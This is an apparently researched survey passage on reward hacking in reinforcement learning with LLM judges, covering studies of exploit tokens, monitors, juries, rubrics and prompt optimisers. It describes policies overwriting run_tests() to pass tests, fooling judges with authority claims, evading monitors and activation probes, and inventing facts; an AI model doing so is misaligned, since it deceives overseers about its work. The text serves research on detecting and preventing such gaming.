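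Two reasons have been proposed for xVerify's resistance. First, an attacker can influence a generative verifier's reasoning. An answer that opens with "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" may lead the verifier to write an explanation that assumes the answer is correct, and then to base its verdict on that explanation. A discriminative verifier writes no explanation before its verdict. Second, training only on right-or-wrong verdicts may teach a model to ignore features that don't affect correctness, whereas a model that learns to write whole explanations may also learn irrelevant associations with style.

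Both reasons are plausible, but Huang and colleagues tested neither. Because xVerify differs from the other verifiers in both training data and output, a fair test would be to fine-tune one base model twice on the same verdicts, once with explanations and once without. Size is an unlikely cause, because a version of xVerify with half a billion parameters resisted the fakes about as well as the larger one. Qwen2.5-72B is generative and accepted only 1.2% of the fakes on average, so a judge that writes explanations is not necessarily easy to fool.

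A verifier that resists gaming also may not improve quality much. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate experiment in which xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### Larger judges and reasoning judges

Larger judges tend to accept fewer fakes, but there are exceptions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which specialises in mathematics, accepted 12.0% of fakes on average, ten times the rate of the general model of the same size. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of one kind of fake that the 14B and 72B versions never accepted. Certain very short replies also fool some of the largest judges.

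Large differences in accuracy between judges matter. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

Policies can game judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, although such judges might notice tricks that others miss. The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports a comparison in which policies gamed non-reasoning judges of every size. With reasoning judges, the policy's outputs also fooled the gold judge, the model whose scores the experiment treated as the true reward. Those outputs won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare responses.

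This result undermines the usual way of detecting gaming, which is to look for a gap between the training judge's score and a better judge's. If both judges overrate the outputs, their scores rise together, as they would if the policy had improved. Gao and colleagues' gold reward model has the same weakness. Distinguishing gaming from improvement requires human readers or a task with an exact answer.

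### What a policy learns from its judge

A judge can also reduce quality by wrongly rejecting good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore earned a higher average reward than "I don't know" only if the judge accepted the answer more than half the time.

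Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability was above a threshold. At the standard threshold of 0.5, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance then raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers. For Llama, an answer then needed a probability above 0.98. The judge now rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

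Llama correctly answered twelve questions about the capitals of former states among the 750 training questions, but the strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. Answering such a question therefore earned an average reward of about 0.08, far less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". After 120 training steps, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training, but it still named the capitals of present-day states.

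When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not lost the answers. But its true reward, which counts "I don't know" as half a right answer, fell from 80.7 to 69.0 out of 100 on new questions from the same dataset.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the twelve verdicts. With a verifier that accepted as many answers as the answer key does, Llama refused 5% of questions about unseen capitals when all twelve training answers were acceptable and 90% when none were. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate would not have revealed the problem, so a developer would have to count refusals separately for each kind of question.

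A judge's errors about a single answer carry over to new questions much less. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions. A policy can memorise a particular wrong answer that the judge accepts, but that answer doesn't help with a different question.

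Yue and Vance trained some policies with an answer key as the judge and others with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model. On new questions, these policies chose which questions to answer about as well as the untrained model did when it answered each one 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most. Training with these more knowledgeable verifiers corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred.

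This led Yue and Vance to try a verifier with no outside knowledge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the answer key; otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the resulting policies scored an average of 0.2 points below those trained with real answer keys, and they refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. The method did worse in one combination, where the model was often confidently wrong, until the researchers required 27 answers to agree. Choosing that threshold requires some labelled examples.

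These results come from short trivia questions and from training with a strong KL penalty, so they may not hold for essays or programs. However, a preference about the form of an answer did spread. When Yue and Vance rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. An exploit such as a lone "{" also concerns form and works on any question, so a policy that learns it on one problem can use it on the next.

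### How a reward for style spread goblins

An accidental preference of this kind affected ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. These mentions became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

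OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a feature that let users choose its personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

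The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. When a model that writes "goblins" more often produces training data for the next model, the next model can learn the habit without encountering the original reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop.

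OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and told the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

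OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would directly test its explanation. The comparison of outputs for the same tasks is still good evidence that the reward favoured the words. The mentions of goblins did little harm and were easy to spot because the words are so unusual. If a reward slightly favoured confident claims, that habit could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice.

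### Combining several judges

Using several judges might cancel out the accidental preferences of any one judge. Developers first tried this with ensembles of reward models, which combine several scores for each output, for example by taking the average or the lowest. Yue and Vance cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which ensembles reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it, partly because the reward models shared errors. A jury applies the same idea to LLM judges, often with a majority vote.

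The benefit of using a majority vote among several judges depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each of five judges accepts a certain kind of bad output 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts such an output only about 5.8% of the time. If all five always make the same errors, the majority still accepts it 20% of the time, which is no better than using one judge.

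Current models are a long way from independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges together carried about two effective votes. On one common definition, the number of effective votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With this formula, nine judges amount to two votes when the correlation is about 0.44. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would never amount to more than 2.3 votes.

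Yue and Vance used a jury of judges in training and found that it did about as much damage as a single strict judge. The individual judges came from different developers but rejected many of the same right answers. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A strict majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers about former states, and the trained policies refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

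Some methods of combining judges' verdicts are designed to correct for errors the judges share. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but another study found that these corrections closed at most 11% of the gap between real judges and independent ones. Neither study used the combined verdicts to train a policy.

### A second judge as a monitor

Developers can use one verifier to score the work and another, called a monitor, to check it for cheating. When the monitor flags a response, the training system can subtract a penalty from the reward or exclude the response from the update.

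*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested monitors on Qwen3-4B. In the main experiment, the policy wrote programs and earned 3 points for passing tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The tests ran through a function called run_tests(), and the policy could pass them by writing its own version of that function. The scorer was an ordinary program, but the monitors were learned verifiers. One was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes.

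With a simple penalty from either monitor, the policy still learned to cheat in most of the ten runs. Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with artificial ones that had access to the correct verdict but gave the wrong one at random 10% or 30% of the time. The artificial monitors prevented cheating as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher initial accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn.

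The rewards show how a monitor with random errors can work. If the penalty is 3 points and the monitor is right 90% of the time, cheating earns

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

on average. Late enough in training for the policy to solve 35% of problems honestly, an honest attempt earns

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

so honesty pays better. By the same calculation, the two are equal when the monitor's accuracy is about 82%. If the policy could solve half the problems, an accuracy of 75% would be enough. This fits another of the team's findings: without any monitor, the policy cheated in all the runs on hard problems but in only 60% of those on easier ones.

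The policy learned to evade the real monitors. When the LLM judge was the monitor, 29% of cheating responses had a block of explanation after the code and 21% had labelled printouts of test results. Both figures were 5% when there was no monitor. The judge was slightly less accurate on responses with these features, but the correlations were very weak (about −0.03), so they account for only a little of its failure.

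Policies trained against the probe first produced kinds of cheating that the probe already tended to miss. Later, their internal activations also changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have with the original model's activations. This is worrying because other tools that read a model's activations might stop working too.

#### Choosing a better monitor

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work as a monitor. Four judges started out about equally accurate, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. After training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, the policy solved 19.4% of test problems without cheating, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Reasoning made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate, apparently because GLM 5.1 was more easily persuaded by comments that justified the cheating.

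Replacing the judge after a policy has learned to evade it may not help much either. In three runs, the accuracy of the training judge, Qwen3 235B, fell by 43%. When Wong and colleagues gave the same responses to three judges that had not been used in training, those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. The judges share errors, which also limits how much juries help.

*Steering RL Training*, an earlier experiment with a similar coding task, had more success with a probe. When the probe's verdicts triggered a penalty, the policy cheated in none of three runs. That probe was trained on examples of this particular kind of cheating, whereas Wong and colleagues trained their main probe on other tasks. When they trained a probe on examples from their own coding task, it also suppressed cheating, although the policy's activations still shifted in runs with a new random seed. Developers can train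 such a probe only after someone has found the exploit.

#### Penalties, screening and their costs

In *Steering RL Training*, penalties prevented more cheating than screening, but they reduced coding ability more when the monitor was inaccurate, because honest programs lost points too. At the same monitor strength, policies trained with screening scored 2.3 points higher on the coding test. The LLM judge in that experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training. Using it to apply penalties still gave some protection, but when it was used for screening, the policy cheated in two of three runs. Screening can also remove so many honest responses that the few remaining cheating ones have a large influence on the update.

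Wong and colleagues found that, with a probe, screening completely prevented the shift in activations. This was probably because the policy no longer gained anything directly from lowering the probe's score. The policy could still cheat in ways the probe missed.

Setting the penalty involves a similar tradeoff. When penalties were small or rare, the policy kept cheating. When the penalty was twice the reward for a correct program and rose with the monitor's score, the policy degenerated into writing only wrong answers in 40% of runs, because avoiding the monitor had become more rewarding than solving the problem.

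These experiments were small and cheap to run. A run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four H200 processors. Reading activations for a probe required a fifth processor and another half hour, bringing the total cost to about $60. The cost of an LLM judge depends on its size, and the results with GLM 5.1 suggest that a cheaper judge may not be worth the savings.

Another intervention, inoculation prompting, needs no monitor. During training, developers tell the policy in its prompt that exploiting loopholes is acceptable, then remove this instruction afterwards in the hope that the policy will stop. In *Steering RL Training*, the results varied widely between runs, and the prompt that prevented the most cheating also reduced coding ability the most.

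Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks, using more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or a probe with screening. In medical conversations, the policy could gain by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Both the judge and the probe reduced such agreement by more than 22 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In the second task, writing short biographies, the policy could gain by inventing facts. The judge reduced gaming by 86 points, but the probe, which caught only 30% of the inventions during training, reduced it by 9.

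All these policies answered without writing out their reasoning first. A monitor has more evidence when a model does write out its reasoning, because the reasoning may mention a plan to cheat. However, Rogero warns that penalising what the monitor finds there can teach the model to cheat without mentioning it.

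## How far the judge's prompt can prevent gaming

Rewriting a judge's instructions is the easiest way to change a scoring system, because the judge model and the training code stay the same. New instructions can change both the scores of ordinary outputs and which exploits score well. The change in ordinary scores is easier to measure, but it often makes no difference to gaming.

A stricter prompt doesn't make an exploit less effective if it lowers every score by the same amount. Suppose a judge scores essays out of 10, and the stricter prompt lowers each score by two points. Best-of-N sampling still selects the same essay. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which also falls by two points, so every advantage stays the same.

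Such shifts matter more when a system combines several judges. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of ten judges with different rubrics to predict simulated human ratings. They made the judges' scores harsher, more generous or more bunched together, to imitate what rewording a rubric might do. These changes kept each judge's ranking of the answers, but the average's R² (the share of the variation in ratings that it explained) fell by up to 40%. A model trained to combine the scores was less affected. The test did not include attempts to game the judges.

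When a judge can only accept or reject outputs, a stricter prompt can increase an exploit's advantage. Suppose the judge accepts 50% of all outputs and 60% of those that contain a certain exploit. By the earlier formula for a pattern's average advantage, the exploit has an advantage of 0.20. If a stricter prompt lowers the two rates to 30% and 50%, the exploit succeeds less often, but its advantage rises to 0.44 because the acceptance rate for honest outputs falls more than the rate for the exploit.

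### Tests of the judge's instructions

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a series of attempts to improve a judge by editing its prompt. The judge rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5 and was often too generous. For example, it gave a service that would run out of memory under heavy use a 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it a 1. The table shows how often the judge's rating exactly matched the reference rating after each edit, and the average difference between the two.

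| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions of each score | 24 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for code with memory leaks | 25 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 of 54 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 of 54 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 of 54 | 0.57 |

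Adding stricter criteria and warnings about known faults to the judge's prompt brought no clear improvement. The only gain came from having the judge explain its rating before giving it, which changed the format of the verdict but not the rubric. However, the best and worst rounds differ by only five repositories, each figure comes from a single run, and a language model supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

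Stricter prompt wording may fail because the judge detects a fault but classifies it as acceptable. One library in the test silently discarded every error. The judge labeled this defensive programming and gave the library 4 out of 5. Telling the judge to look more carefully would not help, because it had already examined that code.

These tests used ordinary code, so they don't show how a judge responds to deliberate tricks. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges replies that contained no answer, such as a colon or the word "Solution". They found that asking the judge to reason step by step was not a reliable defence and sometimes made it easier to fool. Yet the same kind of instruction had more than halved GPT-4's mistakes in the small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues. An instruction can therefore make a judge more accurate on ordinary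 answers without making it harder to game.

Zhao and colleagues also found that these tricks were much less effective when the question was left out of the judge's prompt, possibly because a judge that sees the question solves it and then gives the policy credit for the solution. Leaving out the question changes the judge's input more than its instructions.

Neither set of results involved training a policy against the different prompts. The most direct test would be to train the same policy twice with the same judge model, changing only the judge's instructions, but such experiments are hard to find. Lyu and colleagues used each judge with its own usual prompt, so the judge model and the prompt varied together.

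Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, kept the prompt's wording the same and varied the judge. Each judge received a school mathematics problem with a proposed solution and had to decide whether the final answer was correct. The table shows how three judges of similar size responded to a policy with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of new problems before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
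|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Llama and OLMo accepted almost the same share of wrong answers before training but ended up 13 points apart. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore give much less protection with another. The experiment can't show whether better wording would have helped any of the judges.

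### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

Developers often have a language model write the rubric in a judge's prompt. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rubrics reward dishonest answers. Each of its 169 tasks has a question that cannot be answered from the small set of documents provided, and an honest response has to say so. Each task also has a certificate listing what an honest answer must include and which claims it must avoid. The model that writes the rubric does not see the certificate.

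One task is to give a single probability, to one decimal place, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a seven-criterion rubric worth 100 points. It gave 15 points for stating one percentage, 15 for expressing no doubt, and 20 for putting the chance of preventing infection at 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer that claimed a probability of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no such probability scored 36.

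A lack of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. The judge applied the rubric as written, so the rubric was at fault, as were the medical rubrics that left out accuracy and brevity.

Qin and colleagues tested each rubric in four steps.

1. A language model reads the question and documents and writes a rubric that scores answers from 0 to 100.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer that should score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
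3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one.
4. A final checker, also Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

The attack succeeds if the answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. The attacker succeeded on 8% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics and on 26% when GPT-5.4-mini did. The success rates for the other nine models were in between.

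With rubrics from three Claude models, the attacker succeeded on 52% to 60% of questions that the documents offered too little evidence to answer. It never succeeded on questions with a false premise, perhaps because a model writing a rubric can easily detect that the documents contradict the question.

#### Better and worse rubrics

Qin and colleagues also selected 45 hard tasks on which the attacker had beaten the rubrics of at least two of three reference models. The attacker succeeded on these between 36% and 98% of the time, depending on which model wrote the rubric. They compared these results with those for two other kinds of rubric, using the same attacker, judge and final checker.

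The attacker succeeded on 64% of tasks when the judge used a deliberately poor generic rubric, which asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalised hedging. It succeeded at least as often with the rubrics from seven of the eleven models. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly which false claims to make. The attacker never succeeded when the rubric was based on each task's certificate.

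This comparison is good evidence that the judge's instructions can determine whether an attack works. The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, though, because the final checker used the same certificates. Whoever writes such a rubric must also know in advance that the question has no answer and which false claims to expect.

Whether a rubric resists gaming can also depend on luck. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, the attacker beat some but not all of them on 27 of the 45 tasks. Developers who test one rubric and then generate a new one for training may therefore get a different result.

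#### Adding safety guidance

The models might have written poor rubrics because nobody asked them to guard against dishonest answers. Qin and colleagues therefore added an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise claims that go beyond it. The instruction did not mention that a question might have no answer. The table shows how many hard tasks the attack succeeded on.

| Model that wrote the rubric | Original instructions | With safety guidance |
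|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 16 of 45 | 10 of 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 45 | 16 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 of 45 | 22 of 45 |

The attacker succeeded less often against all three models, but still succeeded on 22% to 49% of the tasks. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it would not be after correcting for three comparisons. Most of the improvement came from questions with too little evidence, where successful attacks fell from 31 to 20 across the three models. On questions where credible sources conflict, they fell only from 27 to 23.

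Qin and colleagues tried one version of the guidance and one rubric per task. They did not check whether the guidance also led to rubrics that penalise confident answers to questions the documents can answer. They gave the guidance to the model that wrote the rubric, so the result doesn't show what effect a warning in the judge's own instructions would have.

#### How the final checker affects the results

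The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on the checker, the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, keeping the same 45 rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, the same attacks by GPT-5.5 and the same scores from the judge. The measured success rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

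All three checkers flagged the 15 attacks that Claude Opus 5 had flagged. Those verdicts could still be wrong, because all three used the same certificates and no human labelled these answers to settle the disagreements. In an earlier test with 40 other answers, one of the benchmark's creators agreed with Claude Opus 5 on 38. The range of 8% to 26% is therefore more useful for comparing rubrics than for estimating how often they fail, and another checker might rank the models differently.

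#### A test without an attacker

The attacker read the rubric and tried to game it, whereas a policy in training usually sees only its rewards. Qin and colleagues therefore ran a small best-of-N test without an attacker. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing a rubric, and the judge used a rubric written by Claude Opus to select one answer per task.

On five tasks, none of the answers was honest, so no rubric could have selected a good one. On the other 13, the rubric always selected an honest answer. Overall, 27.8% of the selected answers violated the certificate, compared with 44.4% for random selection. An imperfect rubric can therefore improve quality when selection is this light. Reinforcement learning searches through far more answers and reinforces those that score well, so it may eventually find the answers the attacker deliberately wrote.

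### Prompts tuned by an optimiser

Developers can also have a language model revise prompts automatically. An optimiser proposes an edit, runs the new prompt on test cases, and keeps the edit if the score improves. This search can still exploit the judge, even though the weights of the model being prompted stay fixed.

Wahi used an optimiser to improve the prompt of an agent that looked for violations in contracts. The agent also had to explain each violation, and a judge compared its explanation with one by a human reviewer. The judge sometimes rejected a sound explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The optimiser then changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of the terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding violations.

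Wahi does not give the number of cases behind these rates, and the test suites that scored explanations this way had only 9 to 19 cases each. If the rates come from one suite, the rise is at most about eleven verdicts.

Wahi calls this overfitting to the judge's phrasing. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the boilerplate would probably fool the same judge on new contracts too. Setting aside some contracts for a final test would reveal the problem only if a person or a different judge graded the explanations.

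In a separate experiment, Wahi tuned the prompt of the judge that rated code and found ordinary overfitting. The judge agreed with human ratings on 80% of the 15 repositories used for tuning, but with the same prompt it agreed with the reference ratings on only 51.9% of all 54. If its verdicts on the first 15 stayed the same, it agreed on about 41% of the other 39. Some of this gap may come from a difference in the reference ratings, since people rated the first 15 repositories and a model rated the rest.

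Keeping the best of many prompts can produce such a gap by chance. Suppose an optimiser tries 20 prompts, each of which would match the reference ratings half the time on average. If their results on 15 test cases are independent, the best prompt will match about 74% of the ratings on average. With 100 test cases, it will match only about 59%. Real prompts share much of their wording, so their results are correlated and the effect is smaller.

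Wahi got more encouraging results on a larger suite of 100 contract-editing cases. The optimiser improved the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases it used and by 10.5 points on the 19 it did not use. This suggests that the improvement carried over to new cases, although a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases means that only two more passed.

An optimiser can also exploit a fault in the software around the judge. In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any scores, so the software filled in a 3 each time. Human ratings tended to be close to 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt. A person noticed the mistake on review.

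*PrefPO* (2026) suggests that optimisers often add questionable instructions. A language model checked benchmark prompts, before and after optimisation, for signs of gaming, such as restrictions that the task's criteria did not require. It flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, 37% of those revised by PrefPO's own method, and 86% of those revised by an optimiser called TextGrad. The increase is large, although some of the flags are debatable. For example, one flagged original asked for startup ideas for developing regions and specified that the response should be in English.

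### Cheap to write, harder to test

A prompt is easier to inspect and correct than a model's weights, because developers can read each edit, compare it with the previous version and undo it within minutes. Anyone who read the agent's revised prompt could have spotted the boilerplate. If a policy had learned the same habit through reinforcement learning, the habit would have been stored in billions of weights, which people can't read directly.

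It is hard to predict a prompt's effect by reading it. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that limiting the length of a prompt edit, unlike a KL penalty, does not limit how much the outputs change, because one added line can change them a great deal. The paper is theoretical and includes no new experiments on language models.

Wahi's earlier experience supports this. A language model reviewed each proposed edit before the system tried it, but at least six of the edits it approved made the results worse, including one that reduced a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The position of an instruction can also matter. Four test cases failed because an agent kept trying to open files it couldn't reach. An instruction to stop fixed two of them when it came after the original order to read the files, and all four when Wahi moved it to the top and stated that it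 took priority.

Developers therefore have to test each edit, which takes far more tokens than writing it. In Wahi's 100-case run, diagnosing the failures, drafting an edit and reviewing it used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases used about 45 million. That test measured only the score under the existing judge. Finding out whether a new judge prompt resists gaming also requires an attacker or a training run.

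A prompt edit is most promising against a known exploit that the policy rarely produces. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, the policy's first exploit was a claim of authority, which the judge accepted 61% of the time. A warning that cut this rate to about 35% would have brought the pattern's exposure just below 1.92, the lowest exposure of any pattern that a policy exploited first in their main runs. Patterns with lower exposures sometimes spread later in a run, but in each case the judge accepted them more often than the first exploit. An imperfect warning could therefore be enough, but it would have to cover the exact wording that the policy uses, because a judge's acceptance rate for one version of a trick could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for tricks of that kind.

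Some exploits have no distinctive feature that a prompt could warn the judge about. In one of Wang's runs, a policy had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Its explanation was clear and correct until the last step, where it gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the solution, even though its prompt already included the question of whether the final answer was correct.

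## How the interface between policy and judge affects gaming

The interface between policy and judge covers the form of the verdict, what the judge sees, and what the policy can see or alter. In the picture-adding problem, an interface that showed the judge only the policy's total and the correct total would have prevented the explanation from misleading the judge.

### Comparing two answers or scoring one

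A judge can score each answer alone (absolute scoring) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging). In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily features unrelated to quality sway each kind of verdict. They recorded which answer each of four open models preferred in pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, long-winded or flattering style, with instructions to keep the facts the same, and the judges evaluated the pair again. The table shows how often they switched to the rewritten answer.

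| Style of the rewritten answer | Pairwise judging | Absolute scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Long-winded | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were not clearly more resistant. The pairwise rate was 37.8% for the large Llama model and 32.8% for the small one, but 32.3% for the large Qwen model and 38.0% for the small one.

Pairwise judging is probably easier to sway than scoring answers separately, because the judge must pick a winner even when the answers are equally good. Suppose a judge would rate two such answers 5.0 out of 7, but an assertive tone adds 0.2 to one of them. If the judge compares them, the assertive answer wins on tone alone. If it scores them separately in whole numbers, both get a 5.

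Another of the team's tests supports this explanation. Both answers in each pair followed all the formatting instructions the judges had to check, so they deserved a tie. The judges gave them equal absolute scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar pattern with two OpenAI models, which judged 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges usually picked a winner. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair disagreed with its majority verdict. A policy can learn to exploit a judge's consistent preference for an assertive tone, but not random reversals like these.

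Absolute scoring can lose its benefit if the scores include fractions. Suppose seven answers in a GRPO group score 5.0 and an eighth scores 5.2 because its tone is more assertive. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the eighth answer has an advantage of about 2.65, which would be the same if the tone had added 2 points or 0.02. With whole-number scores, all eight answers would get a 5 and training would not reinforce the tone. But rounding also hides real improvements of the same size.

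### More accurate but easier to sway

Pairwise judging can be more accurate on ordinary outputs. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two methods against human preferences on generated images and videos. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model agreed with people.

| Task | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 49.1% | 60.5% |
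| Image editing | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Video generation | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Rankings of image-editing models based on pairwise verdicts also correlated more strongly with a public leaderboard of human votes than rankings based on absolute scores did (0.86 versus 0.36). However, one specially trained judge was slightly less accurate on image editing when it compared pairs (73.3%) than when it gave absolute scores (75.0%).

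Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the difficulty of keeping an absolute scale consistent, which a judge doesn't need when it compares two images directly. Ties may also explain part of the difference, because a judge that gives two images the same score can't agree with a person who prefers one of them. Direct comparison's sensitivity to small differences would help when they reflect quality, but hurt when a policy has added them to win.

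These results are compatible with the ones about style because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with people on outputs that nobody had altered to sway it. The MT-Bench test by Tripathi and colleagues measured how often a change of style changed the verdict, whether or not the original verdict was right.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairwise and absolute scoring on pairs of answers in which one followed three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one. With the original answers, both methods usually identified the better one, especially when the other had broken several instructions. When the worse answer had an assertive tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, particularly if that answer had broken only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of absolute scoring barely changed. A developer who tested only the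 original answers would have had little warning of this difference.

Style can also change a model's rank. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably under pairwise judging but much less under absolute scoring. Neither team trained a policy with the two kinds of verdict, so it is unclear which would produce the better policy.

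### Reference answers and extracted answers

Giving the judge a correct answer for comparison makes its task easier, but policies can still game the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run with such a judge in which 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned reviewer also had the correct answers when it accepted gibberish. The correct answer doesn't help if the judge fails to notice that the policy hasn't given an answer to compare with it.

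A judge without a reference answer has to work out the answer itself, which is harder on harder problems. The verifier that caught a far smaller share of wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weak one had no reference. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A judge without references may therefore reward honest work least on hard problems, where the policy gains most from exploits.

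References can also be wrong, and then even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset used to train models that grade mathematical reasoning.

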